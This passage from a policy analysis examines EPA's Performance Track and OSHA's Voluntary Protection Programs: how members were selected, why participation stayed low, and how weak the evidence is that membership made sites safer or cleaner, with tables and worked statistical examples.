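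Members did worse on compliance, which matters more for a program that offered fewer inspections because compliance is what inspectors check. More than a third of the sampled members had more compliance problems than their sector average. The evaluators recommended that EPA add comparisons of compliance and toxic releases to its entry criteria. EPA agreed to all their recommendations but disputed their assessment of the program. The program closed two years later.

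Coglianese and Nash also had a consulting firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, look up members in an EPA model that ranks facilities by the health risk from their toxic releases. The model accounts for each chemical's toxicity, how it spreads and how many people it reaches. Of the 129 members with rankings, 83 (64%) were in the riskier half of all facilities. When ranked only by the weight of the chemicals, 55 of the 129 were in the worst quarter.

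This is consistent with the inspector general's figures. A big chemical plant near a city can be cleaner than most big chemical plants and still pose more risk than the average U.S. facility. The rankings don't adjust for size, output or industry, so they are poor evidence that members were badly run. They do show that neighbors could not take Performance Track membership as a sign that a plant posed little risk.

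### Five pairs of plants

If members were not clearly cleaner than other plants, something else may have set them apart. To look for it, Coglianese, Nash and Jennifer Howard-Grenville compared five members with five similar plants that had never applied. They started with 18 charter members in one region of the country, excluded plants that did not report to the TRI and plants owned by Johnson & Johnson, and picked five of the rest at random. Johnson & Johnson was so heavily involved in the program that its sites would not have been typical.

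The researchers matched each member with a non-member in the same narrow industry category, with a similar compliance history, workforce and surrounding community. The matches were reasonable but rough. "Chem Co." (a pseudonym) had 750 employees and annual sales of $858 million, while its match had 620 employees and sales of $200 million.

The five members and five non-members looked similar on paper. None of the ten plants had broken federal or state environmental rules for at least two years. All ten had some form of environmental management system, but the members' systems were more formal. All five members were certified under ISO 14001, the international standard, compared with one non-member. Toxic releases had fallen since 1987 at every plant except one non-member.

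The researchers then interviewed the environmental manager at each plant. An assistant who did not know which plants were members also classified the answers, to guard against bias from the researchers' own expectations. Managers in both groups described similar pressure from customers, neighbors and regulators, but the groups differed on three matters inside the company.

- **Support from above.** Members' managers said that their bosses backed joining, and one boss had suggested it. At the other plants, managers doubted that their bosses would care much about praise from EPA.
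- **How the plant saw itself.** One member's manager spoke of a "mindset of excellence" on the environment, and another hoped to put a history of pollution problems behind the plant. The non-members' managers treated environmental work as part of running a business properly.
- **Appetite for an audience.** Members' managers called membership "advertising" and wanted to build trust with regulators and community groups. Non-members' managers wanted recognition from customers, and from government they wanted clear minimum standards.

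Coglianese and Nash call this last trait organizational extroversion. They argue that EPA was selecting the most outgoing plants when it thought it was selecting the cleanest.

The interviews are good evidence about motives, but the study is a weak test of whether members performed better. The researchers chose the non-members partly for their similar compliance histories, so the two groups were unlikely to differ much on compliance. They compared whether each plant's toxic releases rose or fell, not whether members released less for their size. With only five pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for members.

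### The survey

Coglianese and Nash, with Jonathan Borck, ran a larger survey to see whether the same pattern held more widely. They sent questionnaires to every facility that had applied to Performance Track and to a random selection of plants in four industries with many members: chemicals, pulp and paper, transportation equipment and electronics. They give the number mailed as 3,947 in one passage and 3,346 in another. The response rates suggest that 3,947 is the whole mailing and 3,346 is the random selection alone.

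The post office returned 14% of the questionnaires sent to applicants and 26% of those sent to randomly selected facilities as undeliverable. Of the facilities that received one, 33% of the applicants and 21% of the random selection replied, for a total of 678 responses. Some facilities in the random selection had also applied, so the final comparison was between 182 applicants and 496 facilities that had never applied.

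The table gives the main differences. Scores are averages, and a higher score means more of the thing in question.

| Survey question | Applicants | Never applied |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers' support for voluntary programs | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Importance of recognition from government | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| How often the plant asks community or environmental groups for their views | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Value of recognition as a top performer | 4.2 | 3.6 |
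| Value of exemption from inspections | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Concern that government will look more closely | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Active in another voluntary program | 75% | 31% |
| Sells its products only to consumers directly | 23% | 10% |
| Areas in which the plant goes beyond legal requirements (of nine) | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Its own rating of its environmental performance | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for inspections, which the two groups valued equally. Applicants cared much more about being seen as good performers and worried less about government attention. They were also larger, averaging 956 employees compared with 593, and had slightly fewer environmental permits and legal obligations.

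The last two rows suggest that applicants performed better. They reported going beyond the law in more areas than other plants did and rated themselves higher. However, these are self-reports, and applicants also showed a stronger wish for a good reputation. Even non-applicants rated themselves 4.2 on a five-point scale, so nearly all plants claimed to be above average. The survey had no independent measure of pollution to check these answers against.

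Low response rates are a further problem. Plants that answer a university's questionnaire are probably more outgoing than those that don't. If so, the non-applicants that replied resembled the applicants more than the other non-applicants did, and the real gap in extroversion was wider than the table shows.

Low awareness also made it harder for Performance Track to find the best plants, since managers who had never heard of the program could not apply. Coglianese and Nash report that 52% of survey respondents outside the program had never heard of it and another 26% knew only a little about it.

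### How hard is VPP's test?

Unlike EPA, OSHA compares applicants with their industries, but it turns few of them away. Four of OSHA's ten regions have kept figures for most years since 1982, and they approved between 83% and 99% of applications. These figures leave out sites that looked at the injury-rate test or the long application and decided not to apply, so they don't show how demanding the test is.

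It asks only that a site be better than average. Suppose that TCIRs in an industry follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.0. Half the sites are then below 3.0 and could pass. The best 5% start 1.64 standard deviations below the average:

3.0 − (1.64 × 1.0) = 1.36

A site with a rate of 2.9 qualifies for Star just as a site with a rate of 1.3 does. (Coglianese and Nash put the start of the top 5% at two standard deviations. That would pick out only the best 2.3%, but their point stands without it.)

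Many small sites go a whole year without a recordable case, while a few sites have many. More than half of an industry's sites can therefore have injury rates below its average, and even more can pass because OSHA lets applicants choose the most favorable of three yearly averages.

Luck also affects which small sites pass. Suppose an industry's average TCIR is 3.0 every year, and two of its workshops have 20 workers each. One is as dangerous as the average site and can expect 0.6 recordable cases a year. The other is twice as dangerous and can expect 1.2. Both are small enough to use the best three of their last four years. Three years at either workshop come to 120,000 hours of work, so either one passes with one case (a rate of 1.7) and fails with two (3.3).

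If injuries happen at random and independently of one another (a Poisson distribution), the average workshop passes 73% of the time and the dangerous one 29%. For a plant with 200 workers, OSHA pools the last three years, and one that was twice as dangerous as average would pass less than 0.1% of the time. These odds cover only the TCIR half of the test, but they show that it is good at keeping dangerous large plants out and much worse at telling small sites apart.

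For small sites, then, much depends on the rest of the review, and Coglianese and Nash doubt that it identifies the best performers. Safety management systems are common across industry, and most chemical plants have had to adopt something similar under a separate OSHA rule since 1992. OSHA has also told applicants that there is no "single correct way to meet VPP requirements", which leaves reviewers little basis for ranking one acceptable system above another.

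### When injuries stay off the log

The rate test also depends on managers recording injuries honestly. The plant in the previous section had 200 workers and 21 recordable cases in three years, for a TCIR of 3.5. It fails in an industry with a steady average of 3.0, where it can have no more than 17 cases. If its managers leave 4 of the 21 cases off the log, little more than one a year, its rate drops to 2.8 and it passes that part of the test.

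Injuries can be undercounted even if nobody falsifies a record. The difference between first aid and a recordable case can be small. A cut closed with adhesive strips counts as first aid, but the same cut closed with stitches is recordable. A worker who fears losing the team's safety bonus may also not report an injury.

Under-recording helps a site only if the site leaves out a larger share of its cases than its competitors do. The industry average also comes from employers' own records, so if everyone under-recorded to the same degree, the average would fall along with the site's rate. The test therefore favors both sites with fewer injuries and sites with less complete logs, and the rate alone can't be used to distinguish them.

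OSHA's reviewers can sometimes find injuries missing from a site's log, either from first-aid records or because a worker mentions one. They would find it harder to spot an injury that left no record and that nobody mentions. In its 2009 audit, GAO described a VPP site that OSHA had cited for discrepancies in its injury and illness logs after inspectors came to investigate a death there. The case shows that a site with faulty logs can be a member, but not how many other such members there are.

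### What defenders can say for the selection

To justify inspection relief, an agency needs members that are less likely to have serious problems than the sites its inspectors will visit instead, but the members don't all have to be among the very best. The inspector general found that most sampled Performance Track members were better than their sector averages, and Yu and Coglianese found that EPA had turned away the plants with heavier toxic releases. VPP's rate test makes it very hard for a large plant with twice its industry's injury rate to get in. Coglianese and Nash, who are critical of both programs, found nothing to suggest that Performance Track members in general were "anything but decent environmental actors".

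The argument that inspectors can skip members because they are good performers is stronger for VPP than for Performance Track. Of 35 Performance Track members, 13 have more compliance problems than their sector average, so inspectors who skip members will miss many violations. The argument also applies only to sites' performance when they join, and some members' rates rose later.

Openness to the agency has some value of its own, because a regulator can act sooner on a leak the plant reports than on one it has to find itself. In the paired interviews, members' managers said they could discuss minor compliance problems frankly with regulators they already knew. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2008) note that environmental leadership programs mainly try to improve industry's environmental performance but also serve other social goals, and that nearly all require members to report regularly to the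 public on their environmental impact.

OSHA may also learn something from a plant's willingness to join that it can't learn from the injury rate. A plant with something to hide has more to lose by inviting reviewers in, so such plants may mostly stay away. The survey mildly supports this idea, since applicants to Performance Track were less worried about closer scrutiny than other plants were. But a manager may be relaxed about regulators because the plant is clean or because the manager is good at dealing with them, and the survey can't separate the two.

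Applying to Performance Track was a weaker signal, because a facility could join without a visit and so risked less if it had problems.

The agencies did not have to call their members the best. OSHA could accurately describe a Star site as one whose recorded injury rates were below an industry average and whose safety system its reviewers had examined in person. EPA could have said that a Performance Track facility had no recent record of serious violations and had promised to make certain improvements. Those descriptions would be less impressive, but a job applicant or a neighbor could rely on them.

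## Why did so few firms join?

Firms stayed out mostly because their managers saw little benefit in joining or had never heard of the programs. OSHA also lacked the staff to review many more sites.

Performance Track had 547 members when EPA closed it. About 700,000 US facilities need an environmental permit, so Coglianese and Nash estimate that the program reached less than 0.1% of its potential members. Many of the members belonged to a few organizations. Johnson & Johnson, for example, owned nearly all of the pharmaceutical and medical equipment plants, which made up about 14% of the membership.

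VPP had about 2,200 sites in December 2015, or 0.03% of some 8 million workplaces. That count may be too high, since OSHA's list of active sites gave no contact person for more than 390 of them. The table combines counts from OSHA's *VPP Facts* (2002), ISHN's *Growth in VPP tails off*, Johnson's *VPP level of engagement in mid-2014* (2014), and OSHA's *Current Federal and State-Plan Sites in the VPP* (2019).

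| Date | Sites under federal OSHA | Sites under state agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | 610 | 230 | 840 |
| 2010 (peak) | 1,720 | about 720 | 2,436 |
| July 2014 | 1,534 | 759 | 2,293 |
| July 2019 | 1,398 | 732 | 2,130 |

OSHA's figures roughly agree with BIC Magazine's total of nearly 1,900 sites for early 2026. OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,056 sites under federal jurisdiction, about a quarter fewer than in 2019, though it may leave out sites that sent no data. State agencies had about 765 sites in October 2020, according to OSHA's *Current VPP Statistics* (2020). If the state number has held steady, the total is about 1,820.

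### The recruitment drives

EPA officials recruited hard for Performance Track. Before each application round they sent a postcard to every US facility certified under ISO 14001, then followed up by telephone. These facilities were good prospects because they already had the kind of management system EPA required. In 2004 the head of EPA, Michael Leavitt, wrote to the chief executives of 18 major companies, urging them to enroll their facilities. Yet in 2007 the program had only one member for every ten ISO 14001 facilities in the country.

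Performance Track also kept losing members. By the end of 2008, 236 of the facilities EPA had admitted were no longer members, 154 of them by choice. Losses peaked in 2004, when the first members' three-year terms ran out and about a quarter of them did not reapply. Managers most often said they were leaving because their plant had closed, been sold or been reorganized, but a significant number found the reports a burden or saw too little value in membership.

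OSHA originally meant Star to be small, with standards that few sites could meet. But in September 2002 John Henshaw, then head of the agency, set a goal of 8,000 sites, about ten times the existing number. OSHA's national office gave each region a nonbinding target for new approvals and encouraged federal facilities to join. By the end of 2008 almost 200 member sites belonged to federal agencies or the Postal Service, including 157 post offices, mail processing centers and other postal facilities. OSHA also admitted seven of its own area offices. Membership nearly tripled between 2002 and 2010 but peaked at less than a third of Henshaw's goal.

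Much of VPP's earlier growth came from companies that already belonged. Mobil Chemical had 24 sites in 1987, about a third of the membership, and ISHN's *OSHA's VPP continues to grow* (2000) reported that existing member companies had led the expansion of the late 1990s by adding more sites. A company that has taken one plant through the process probably finds the next application easier than a newcomer that has to learn everything from the start.

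### The participation paradox

Coglianese and Nash argue that programs like these were bound to stay small. Looking across EPA's voluntary programs, they found that those with the largest rewards tended to have the fewest members, and they called this the participation paradox. They explain it as follows:

1. An agency wants more members, so it offers a larger reward, such as relief from some reports or inspections.
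2. The larger reward exposes the agency to more risk. It can't see most of what a member does, and if a plant it has praised and excused from oversight has a serious spill, officials will have to answer to Congress, the press and advocacy groups.
3. The agency protects itself by asking more of members, through longer forms, outside audits, annual reports and visits.
4. Most firms think the extra reward is worth less than the extra work, so fewer of them apply.

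Suppose a plant manager values an EPA certificate at $300 and can get it by writing a letter that takes $100 worth of time. The manager will write the letter. Now suppose EPA also offers relief from some reports, which the manager values at $1,000, but requires an application, an audit and annual reports that cost the plant $8,000. The manager won't apply, even though the reward is more than four times as large.

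Under this argument, more firms should still have joined if EPA had offered greater rewards without changing its entry requirements. Coglianese and Nash think a government could in principle offer enough to attract many firms to even a demanding program, but that politics would force it to tighten entry still further.

EPA went through the second step in 2005, when it proposed larger benefits for Performance Track members. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that members would face less monitoring and oversight. Another group, the Environmental Integrity Project, joined about 30 others in asking EPA to delay any expansion until it could show that the program's benefits to society justified the regulatory relief. EPA went on to adopt only one notable benefit, which let some members apply to inspect their hazardous waste tanks monthly instead of daily or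 weekly.

The reward that caused this trouble was worth little to most firms. EPA estimated that the reporting and waste-storage relief it introduced in 2004 would save members about $700,000 over three years. With about 300 members at the time, that averaged less than $800 a year each. Coglianese and Nash give $1,350 a year per facility, which fits EPA's total only if about 170 facilities benefited. Some managers didn't want the longer storage time, because keeping more waste on site raised the risk of a spill and a lawsuit.

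### One letter or 26 months of negotiation

Three EPA programs show the pattern most clearly.

| | 33/50 | Performance Track | Project XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| To join | A short letter promising to cut releases of at least one of 17 chemicals, by any amount | A 29-page application, an audited management system, four commitments and annual reports | An agreement negotiated with EPA, the state and local groups, followed by a federal rule for that one site |
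| Main reward | A certificate signed by the head of EPA | Publicity, low priority for routine inspections, modest relief from paperwork | Waivers from specific environmental rules |
| Members | About 1,300 companies | 547 facilities at its close | About 50 projects |

EPA made joining 33/50 about as easy as it could. It wrote a one-paragraph sample letter for companies to copy, accepted letters with no measurable target, and never checked whether a company had kept its promise. It invited about 8,000 companies in three rounds, starting with the "Top 600", which together released about two-thirds of the targeted chemicals. More than half of those companies joined, but only about 13% of the smaller polluters invited later did.

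In all, about one in six invited companies signed up. Joining took only a single paragraph, so the effort involved can hardly explain why the rest did not. Many firms evidently put almost no value on a certificate from EPA, so a shorter form would not have persuaded them to join.

Project XL was the opposite case. President Clinton said that EPA would complete 50 agreements in the first year, but the fiftieth came in December 2000, five years after the launch. Agreements took 26 months on average, and companies in the early projects spent about $350,000 on each proposal. EPA could still reject a proposal after everyone else had agreed to it.

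The chip maker Intel attended about 100 meetings of four to six hours each to get its agreement. In return, one of its Arizona plants could change its manufacturing processes without seeking a new permit each time, which eliminated 30 to 50 reviews a year and was estimated to save the company millions of dollars. A large enough reward can justify a long application process, but few firms had as much to gain as Intel.

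The membership counts are not strictly comparable, because 33/50 counted companies and the others counted sites or projects. But adjusting for the number of eligible firms would make 33/50 look even more popular, because it drew its 1,300 members from about 10,000 eligible companies, whereas any facility in the country could apply to Performance Track.

### Twenty-nine programs

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Coglianese and Nash examined all 29 national EPA programs that offered members something in return for a commitment. With a graduate student, they scored each program from 1 to 3 on how hard it was to join and on its benefits. A program scored 1 for entry if applicants only had to send a short form, and 3 if EPA or an outside body also screened or trained them. Programs that offered only the usual publicity, logo and technical help scored 2 for benefits, and those that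 offered more, notably relief from regulations, scored 3.

| | Low benefits | Medium benefits | High benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy entry | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium entry | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Strict entry | 0 | 0 | 3 |

No program combined easy entry with high benefits, which supports the claim that agencies tie larger rewards to tougher demands, though the published table accounts for only 28 of the 29 programs. Agencies may also set strict requirements first and then add benefits to make up for them. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge this possibility, and their data can't rule it out.

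Programs with stricter entry requirements had fewer members on average. SunWise, at one extreme, had about 13,000 members. It sent schools teaching materials about the dangers of sun exposure in return for a simple form. Sustainable Futures, at the other extreme, offered chemical companies faster handling under the toxic substances law. Companies had to send staff to two and a half days of training and submit five to ten risk assessments of new chemicals. Eight firms had joined, and only three had qualified for the faster handling.

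This comparison is weak evidence that strict entry drove firms away. SunWise could recruit from every school in the country, while Sustainable Futures was useful only to firms that develop new chemicals. SunWise also accounts for most of the high average membership of the six easy programs, adding nearly 2,200 to it. Coglianese and Nash say they would probably have classed SunWise as an educational program if EPA had not treated it as a partnership. They also did not control for how hard EPA promoted each program, whether firms expected new regulation, or what the promised actions cost.

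Because 18 programs fall in the middle cell, the argument about larger rewards rests on the four with high benefits. One of those four, Performance Track, does not fit the argument well. It had 370 members at the end of 2005, five years after its first intake, or about 74 for each year it had run. The median program had 34. Performance Track outgrew most of EPA's easier programs despite its strict entry requirements, perhaps because it was open to every industry and EPA promoted it heavily.

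The best-controlled comparison is between two awards to school districts for air quality in schools. They had similar benefits, but one was easier to get. The easier award had 54 members and the harder one 44. If each district had chosen between them at random, a gap of at least ten would still have appeared more than a third of the time. Because the benefits were similar, the comparison also cannot show whether larger rewards attract more members.

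OSHA's latest changes to VPP follow the pattern that Coglianese and Nash describe. Elite status offers more benefits but has a stricter test, while the Safety Champions Program is easy to join and offers little. In *Remarks for Voluntary Protection Programs Participants' Association 2025 Safety+ Symposium* (Laihow, 2025), OSHA's acting head presented both as parts of one pathway that would also reach more small businesses. If this pattern holds, most of the growth in participation will come from Safety Champions.

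### What managers said they wanted

Managers' answers are better evidence that the rewards were too small. In the survey that Coglianese and Nash ran with Borck, plants that had never applied to Performance Track rated six possible drawbacks of voluntary programs. Their biggest concern, at 3.8 out of 5, was that the benefits did not outweigh the costs. Time taken from other work scored 3.5 and paperwork 3.4. Applicants worried less about all of these, but the balance of costs and benefits was their biggest concern too, at 3.3.

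The survey also asked about eight possible benefits. Applicants ranked exemption from inspections last, and plants that had never applied ranked it second to last. Both groups cared more about flexibility, faster permits and help when they had a compliance problem. EPA had taken a political risk to offer an exemption that managers valued less than most of the other benefits.

Members gave similar answers when EPA surveyed them in 2004 and 2006, with response rates of 73% and 76%. In 2004 they said they had joined and stayed mainly for a friendly working relationship with EPA and state agencies. They wanted more regulatory relief but had not joined for it, and they asked EPA to do more to publicize their membership locally. In 2006 most said the program's business value at least matched its cost to them, but they still wanted more benefits and less paperwork. The surveys left out firms that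 had decided against joining, and many dissatisfied members had already left.

Similar complaints appeared in a study of plant managers' views that OSHA commissioned in 1983, a year after VPP began. Many employers thought the program offered too little and the application was burdensome. Some also feared that joining would bring interference or enforcement from OSHA.

Not every absent firm had weighed the costs and benefits, however, since many managers had never heard of Performance Track.

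### When the agency is the bottleneck

OSHA must visit every site it admits and return every few years, so its staffing limits VPP's size however many firms apply. According to testimony published by ISHN, the program's rapid growth after 2003 left OSHA with a backlog of reapproval visits by 2012. Johnson reports that David Michaels, who ran OSHA under President Obama, blamed budget constraints for the fall in the number of federal sites after 2010.

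Laihow said that volunteer reviewers joined 182 VPP visits in 2024 and that more than 70% of visits include one, which implies fewer than 260 visits that year. If OSHA returns to each site about every four years, that is enough for roughly 1,000 members, close to the 1,056 in its 2024 data. The match is consistent with staffing limiting membership but doesn't prove it, because a smaller program also needs fewer visits. At one visit every four years, Henshaw's 8,000 sites would have needed about 2,000 visits a year from federal and state agencies, not counting visits to new applicants.

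Congress may test whether a shortage of reviewers kept firms out. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Assistance Program, Retirement Oversight Advance in House* (2025) reported that a House committee had approved, with only Republican votes, a bill requiring OSHA to spend at least 5% of its funds on VPP. The members' association puts the current share below 1%, according to Safety+Health's *Amid push to deregulate OSHA and cut budgets, lawmakers debate compliance assistance*. If OSHA spends the 5% and few new firms apply, the shortage was not the main obstacle.

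## Did membership make sites safer or cleaner?

By 2009, when Performance Track closed and GAO published its audit of VPP, neither OSHA nor EPA had shown that membership made sites safer or cleaner than they would otherwise have been, though both had published impressive results for their members. The best-studied program of this kind is EPA's 33/50, which asked companies to cut their toxic releases. Its apparent effect shrank when researchers made stricter comparisons.

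### What the agencies claimed

OSHA's main evidence for VPP is that members' injury rates are below their industries' averages. In 2008 it reported that members under federal jurisdiction had, on average, a total case incident rate 54% below their industries' and a rate of cases involving days away from work, restricted duty or job transfer 53% below. Officials told GAO that this gap, about 50%, was the best measure of the program's performance. They had no plans to evaluate VPP further because they thought the low rates made further evaluation unnecessary.

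EPA added up the gains that members described in their annual reports. According to Coglianese and Nash, EPA's final progress report listed savings of 2.87 billion gallons of water and a cut of 1.26 million tons in non-hazardous waste. These totals are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones EPA published in its 2007 reply to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

| Members' total gains, as EPA gave them | Early 2007 | Final report, 2009 |
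|---|---|---|
| Water saved | 3.5 billion gallons | 2.87 billion gallons |
| Hazardous waste cut | 133,000 tons | 68,146 tons |
| Greenhouse gases cut (CO2 equivalent) | 97,000 metric tons | 366,948 metric tons |
| Land conserved | more than 14,000 acres | 24,864 acres |

A running total would normally grow as a program adds years and members, but two of these shrank, and the one for hazardous waste fell by almost half. EPA may have corrected earlier figures or changed its method of counting, or some members' results may have worsened after 2007.

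EPA did not validate the figures members sent in. It left out results its staff did not trust, and staff told the EPA Office of Inspector General that they had excluded more than they would have liked. Members reported only on the goals they had chosen, so EPA could miss increases in other pollution at the same plant.

Even accurate totals would not have shown whether the program caused the reductions. In 2005 John Walke, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, urged EPA to find out whether the reductions "would have occurred anyway".

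### Half the industry average

If OSHA admits only sites with below-average injury rates, its members will have below-average rates whether or not VPP prevents any injuries. The gap can be large. Take an invented industry with ten plants of equal size and these TCIRs:

0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9

The industry's average TCIR is 3.0, and six plants are below it. If OSHA admitted all six, their average TCIR on the day they joined would be 1.33, 56% below the industry average. OSHA could therefore publish a figure as good as the one it actually publishes before VPP had changed anything.

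VPP may still have lowered its members' rates, but OSHA can't show this with the gap alone. It would need to compare members with similar sites outside the program, and GAO found in 2009 that OSHA had not done so.

The rates also contain errors. GAO compared the rates that a random sample of 184 member sites had reported each year with the rates OSHA's reviewers noted for the same periods. It could make the comparison for 57% of the sites, about 105, and found discrepancies at 35% of those. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. GAO did not say how many of the discrepancies made a site look safer than it was.

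Some employees at member sites told GAO that managers used VPP's injury-rate requirements to press workers not to report injuries, which would lower a site's rate without making the site safer.

Other employees described benefits to GAO. At one site, they said the program had dealt with several safety problems that workers had been trying for years to have corrected. Those failed attempts are good evidence that the site would not have made the repairs without the program. Interviews can't show how common either experience was.

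### A lucky three years

A site's own improvement can mislead too, because injury counts vary by chance. Take an invented plant with 300 full-time workers, who together work 600,000 hours a year. Its true TCIR is 3.0, meaning the rate it would average over many years if nothing about its safety changed. In three years the plant can expect 27 recordable cases:

3.0 × 1,800,000 / 200,000 = 27

The actual number will usually be a little higher or lower. If injuries again happen at random, following a Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly k cases is:

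P(k) = e^(−27) × 27^k / k!

Summing this formula over k from 0 to 20 gives 0.101. So the plant has about a one-in-ten chance of recording 20 cases or fewer, a rate of 2.2 or lower, even if it is no safer than before.

Such a plant is most likely to get into VPP just after a lucky spell. Suppose the industry's average TCIR is 2.5 every year. The plant then needs 22 cases or fewer to pass that half of the test, which will happen about 20% of the time. Of 100 identical plants, about 20 would pass, with an average recorded rate of 2.2. Over the next three years, their average would return to about 3.0.

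The rate at these 20 plants fell by about a quarter between earlier years and the three years used to admit them, then rose by about a third after admission. An evaluator could conclude that the plants had improved greatly or that VPP had made them careless, depending on which periods were compared. This pattern is regression to the mean, and it will appear whenever an agency picks sites for their recent good results.

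Comparing member sites with sites outside the program doesn't remove the effect of luck unless the outside sites had a similar run of it. An evaluator could reduce that effect by looking at the five or ten years before each site applied, not only the three years OSHA used to admit it.

### The Gallup study

OSHA once commissioned a study of what VPP had achieved. GAO had reported in 2004 that OSHA's cooperative programs looked promising but that the agency lacked the data to judge them. According to ISHN, employers and workers at the nine sites GAO visited said injuries had fallen and they got on better with each other and with OSHA. GAO advised OSHA to evaluate the programs fully before expanding them.

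*Evaluation of the Voluntary Protection Program* (Simon, Wells and Abraham 2005) reports the findings of a study by the polling company Gallup. OSHA wanted to know how much the program had changed members' injury and illness rates, and how its outreach and mentoring had affected new and potential members. Gallup sent an online questionnaire, the *VPP Safety Officers Survey* (2005), to all 834 sites in the federal program, asking for injury and illness data and information about mentoring. Gallup's *Results of the Web Questionnaire* (2005) includes tables of the sites' DART rates for the five years before OSHA accepted them, and their TCIR and DART rates afterwards.

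GAO reviewed Gallup's study in 2009 and concluded that its findings were neither reliable nor valid and could not be used to show that VPP was effective. Only 46% of the sites responded, and 34%, about 280 sites, completed the questionnaire. Nobody checked the injury figures they supplied. Gallup did not measure other influences on injury rates, and it devoted two-thirds of the report to mentoring and outreach, which GAO did not consider measures of the program's performance.

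A hypothetical example shows why the response rate matters. Suppose injury rates had fallen at half of the 834 sites. Managers with good news are probably more willing to fill in a form for OSHA. If 45% of the improved sites and 23% of the others completed it, the overall response rate would be 34%, as in the real survey. But two-thirds of the completed forms would show an improvement, even though only half of the sites had improved.

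Gallup also surveyed only current members, so it missed sites that had left. Coglianese and Nash cite an OSHA count of 979 sites that voluntarily withdrew from VPP between 1982 and 2013. If sites with rising injury rates are more likely to withdraw, the remaining members will look better over time even if no site improves.

Even with a better response rate, Gallup could not have told how much of any fall in members' injury rates would have happened without VPP, because it did not survey non-members. Comparing rates just before and just after acceptance can also mislead, because some sites may have qualified on three unusually lucky years.

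### Two facilities out of thirty

Performance Track's staff had a more specific record, because each member promised particular improvements over three years. The EPA Office of Inspector General examined the commitments of a sample of 40 members. They had improved on their starting points by an average of 16%, with a median of 11%. Results ranged from a 57% decline to a 100% improvement, and five members had got worse.

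Thirty of the 40 Performance Track facilities reviewed had completed a full three-year cycle, and only two of those had met all their commitments. The other 28 most commonly met half of theirs. EPA answered that the commitments were "stretch goals", like the ambitious earnings targets that companies announce and sometimes miss. It added that the 30 facilities had met half of their 118 goals, which it called an indication of "significant success".

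Both sides were describing the same result. The 30 facilities had 118 goals, about four each, and met half of them. If each facility had an even chance of meeting each goal, one in 16 would meet all four, or about two of the 30, and the most common score would be two out of four. The finding that two facilities met all their goals sounds much worse than the finding that half the goals were met, but it adds almost no information.

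EPA's defense is partly reasonable, because a plant that aims to cut its waste by 30% and manages 20% has done more than one that promises 5% and delivers it. But EPA had also presented the goals as public commitments, and neighbors could not have guessed that about half would go unmet. Under the program's rules, a facility could lose its membership for making no progress, but not for missing its goals. The evaluators recommended that EPA encourage members to set commitments and achieve them, so that the public would know what to expect.

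EPA's own analysis was more favorable. Members that finished their three years in 2005 achieved 105% of their combined goal for saving energy, 96% for water and 135% for hazardous waste. Yet an internal review of facilities finishing between 2003 and 2005 found that, on average, 46% of those that made a given type of commitment had missed it. Program staff explained that one facility could skew the combined result. For example, if ten plants each promise to cut 10 tons of waste, and nine cut 5 tons while the tenth cuts 60, the group achieves 105% of its goal even though nine plants missed theirs.

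A federal law on measuring results required EPA to set yearly targets for Performance Track, and these also showed large swings. The table lists five of the six. A minus sign means that members' use or pollution went up.

| Reduction in | 2005 target | 2005 result | 2006 target | 2006 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water use (million gallons) | 600 | 528 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Solid waste (tons) | 200,000 | −22,000 | 300,000 | 48,200 |
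| Air emissions (tons) | 6,000 | 7,700 | 35,000 | 24,400 |
| Water discharges (tons) | 10,000 | 7,700 | 10,000 | 16,903 |
| Materials use (tons) | 15,000 | −150,000 | 20,000 | 24,719 |

The sixth target was for energy use, which rose among members in 2005 and then fell in 2006 by less than EPA had planned. The program met one of its six targets in 2005 and three in 2006. EPA replied that it had too little history to forecast well, and that every improvement was voluntary and went beyond what the law required.

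Members' use of materials rose by 150,000 tons in the 2005 results and fell by about 25,000 tons in the 2006 results. A swing that large is unlikely to have depended mainly on how well EPA ran the program. Changes in output at a few big plants are a more likely cause, so EPA could not fairly take credit for the 2006 decrease while blaming the economy for the 2005 increase.

### What would the members have done anyway?

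Managers' accounts suggest that joining changed little at first. When Coglianese, Nash and a colleague interviewed managers at five member plants, the managers often called joining Performance Track an "easy decision" because they already had a management system and met most of the other requirements. EPA designed the program to reward leaders, so this is unsurprising, but EPA can't count work done before joining as a benefit of the program.

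The interviews don't show what members did after joining. A plant that found it easy to join might still have worked hard on four new goals. EPA told its Office of Inspector General it had anecdotal evidence that some members added goals or strengthened their management systems and public outreach to qualify or stay in the program. The agency was designing a survey to collect such evidence more systematically. It also accepted that it could not attribute members' gains solely to the program, since other pressures push firms to improve.

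In EPA's 2006 survey of Performance Track members, most said the program had contributed to a culture of continuous improvement at their facility and had improved their relationship with EPA, according to Borck, Coglianese and Nash in *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs*. They gave these opinions to the agency that ran the program.

EPA also hoped for benefits it could not measure in tons. In Colorado, state officials and EPA's Denver office were working with one Performance Track member and three public sewage treatment plants on a plan to coordinate their monitoring of a river. The partners expected to learn more about the river's health for the same effort. The program may well have helped bring them together, but the plan was still a proposal when EPA described it in 2007.

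Borck and colleagues explain that to show the program caused such gains, EPA would have needed the same information from non-members, who have less reason to provide it. EPA would also have had to account for the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently because they know they are being studied. A member that reports to EPA every year may try harder for a while simply because someone is reading its reports.

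EPA could have compared members' toxic releases with those of non-members. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that 14 of the 27 sampled members with data had reduced their releases since joining, and four had increased them. This is weak evidence that membership reduced releases, because they had also fallen at four of the five non-members in Coglianese and Nash's matched pairs. The evaluators concluded that members' results "cannot, in fact, be attributed to program participation".

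### RAND's assessment

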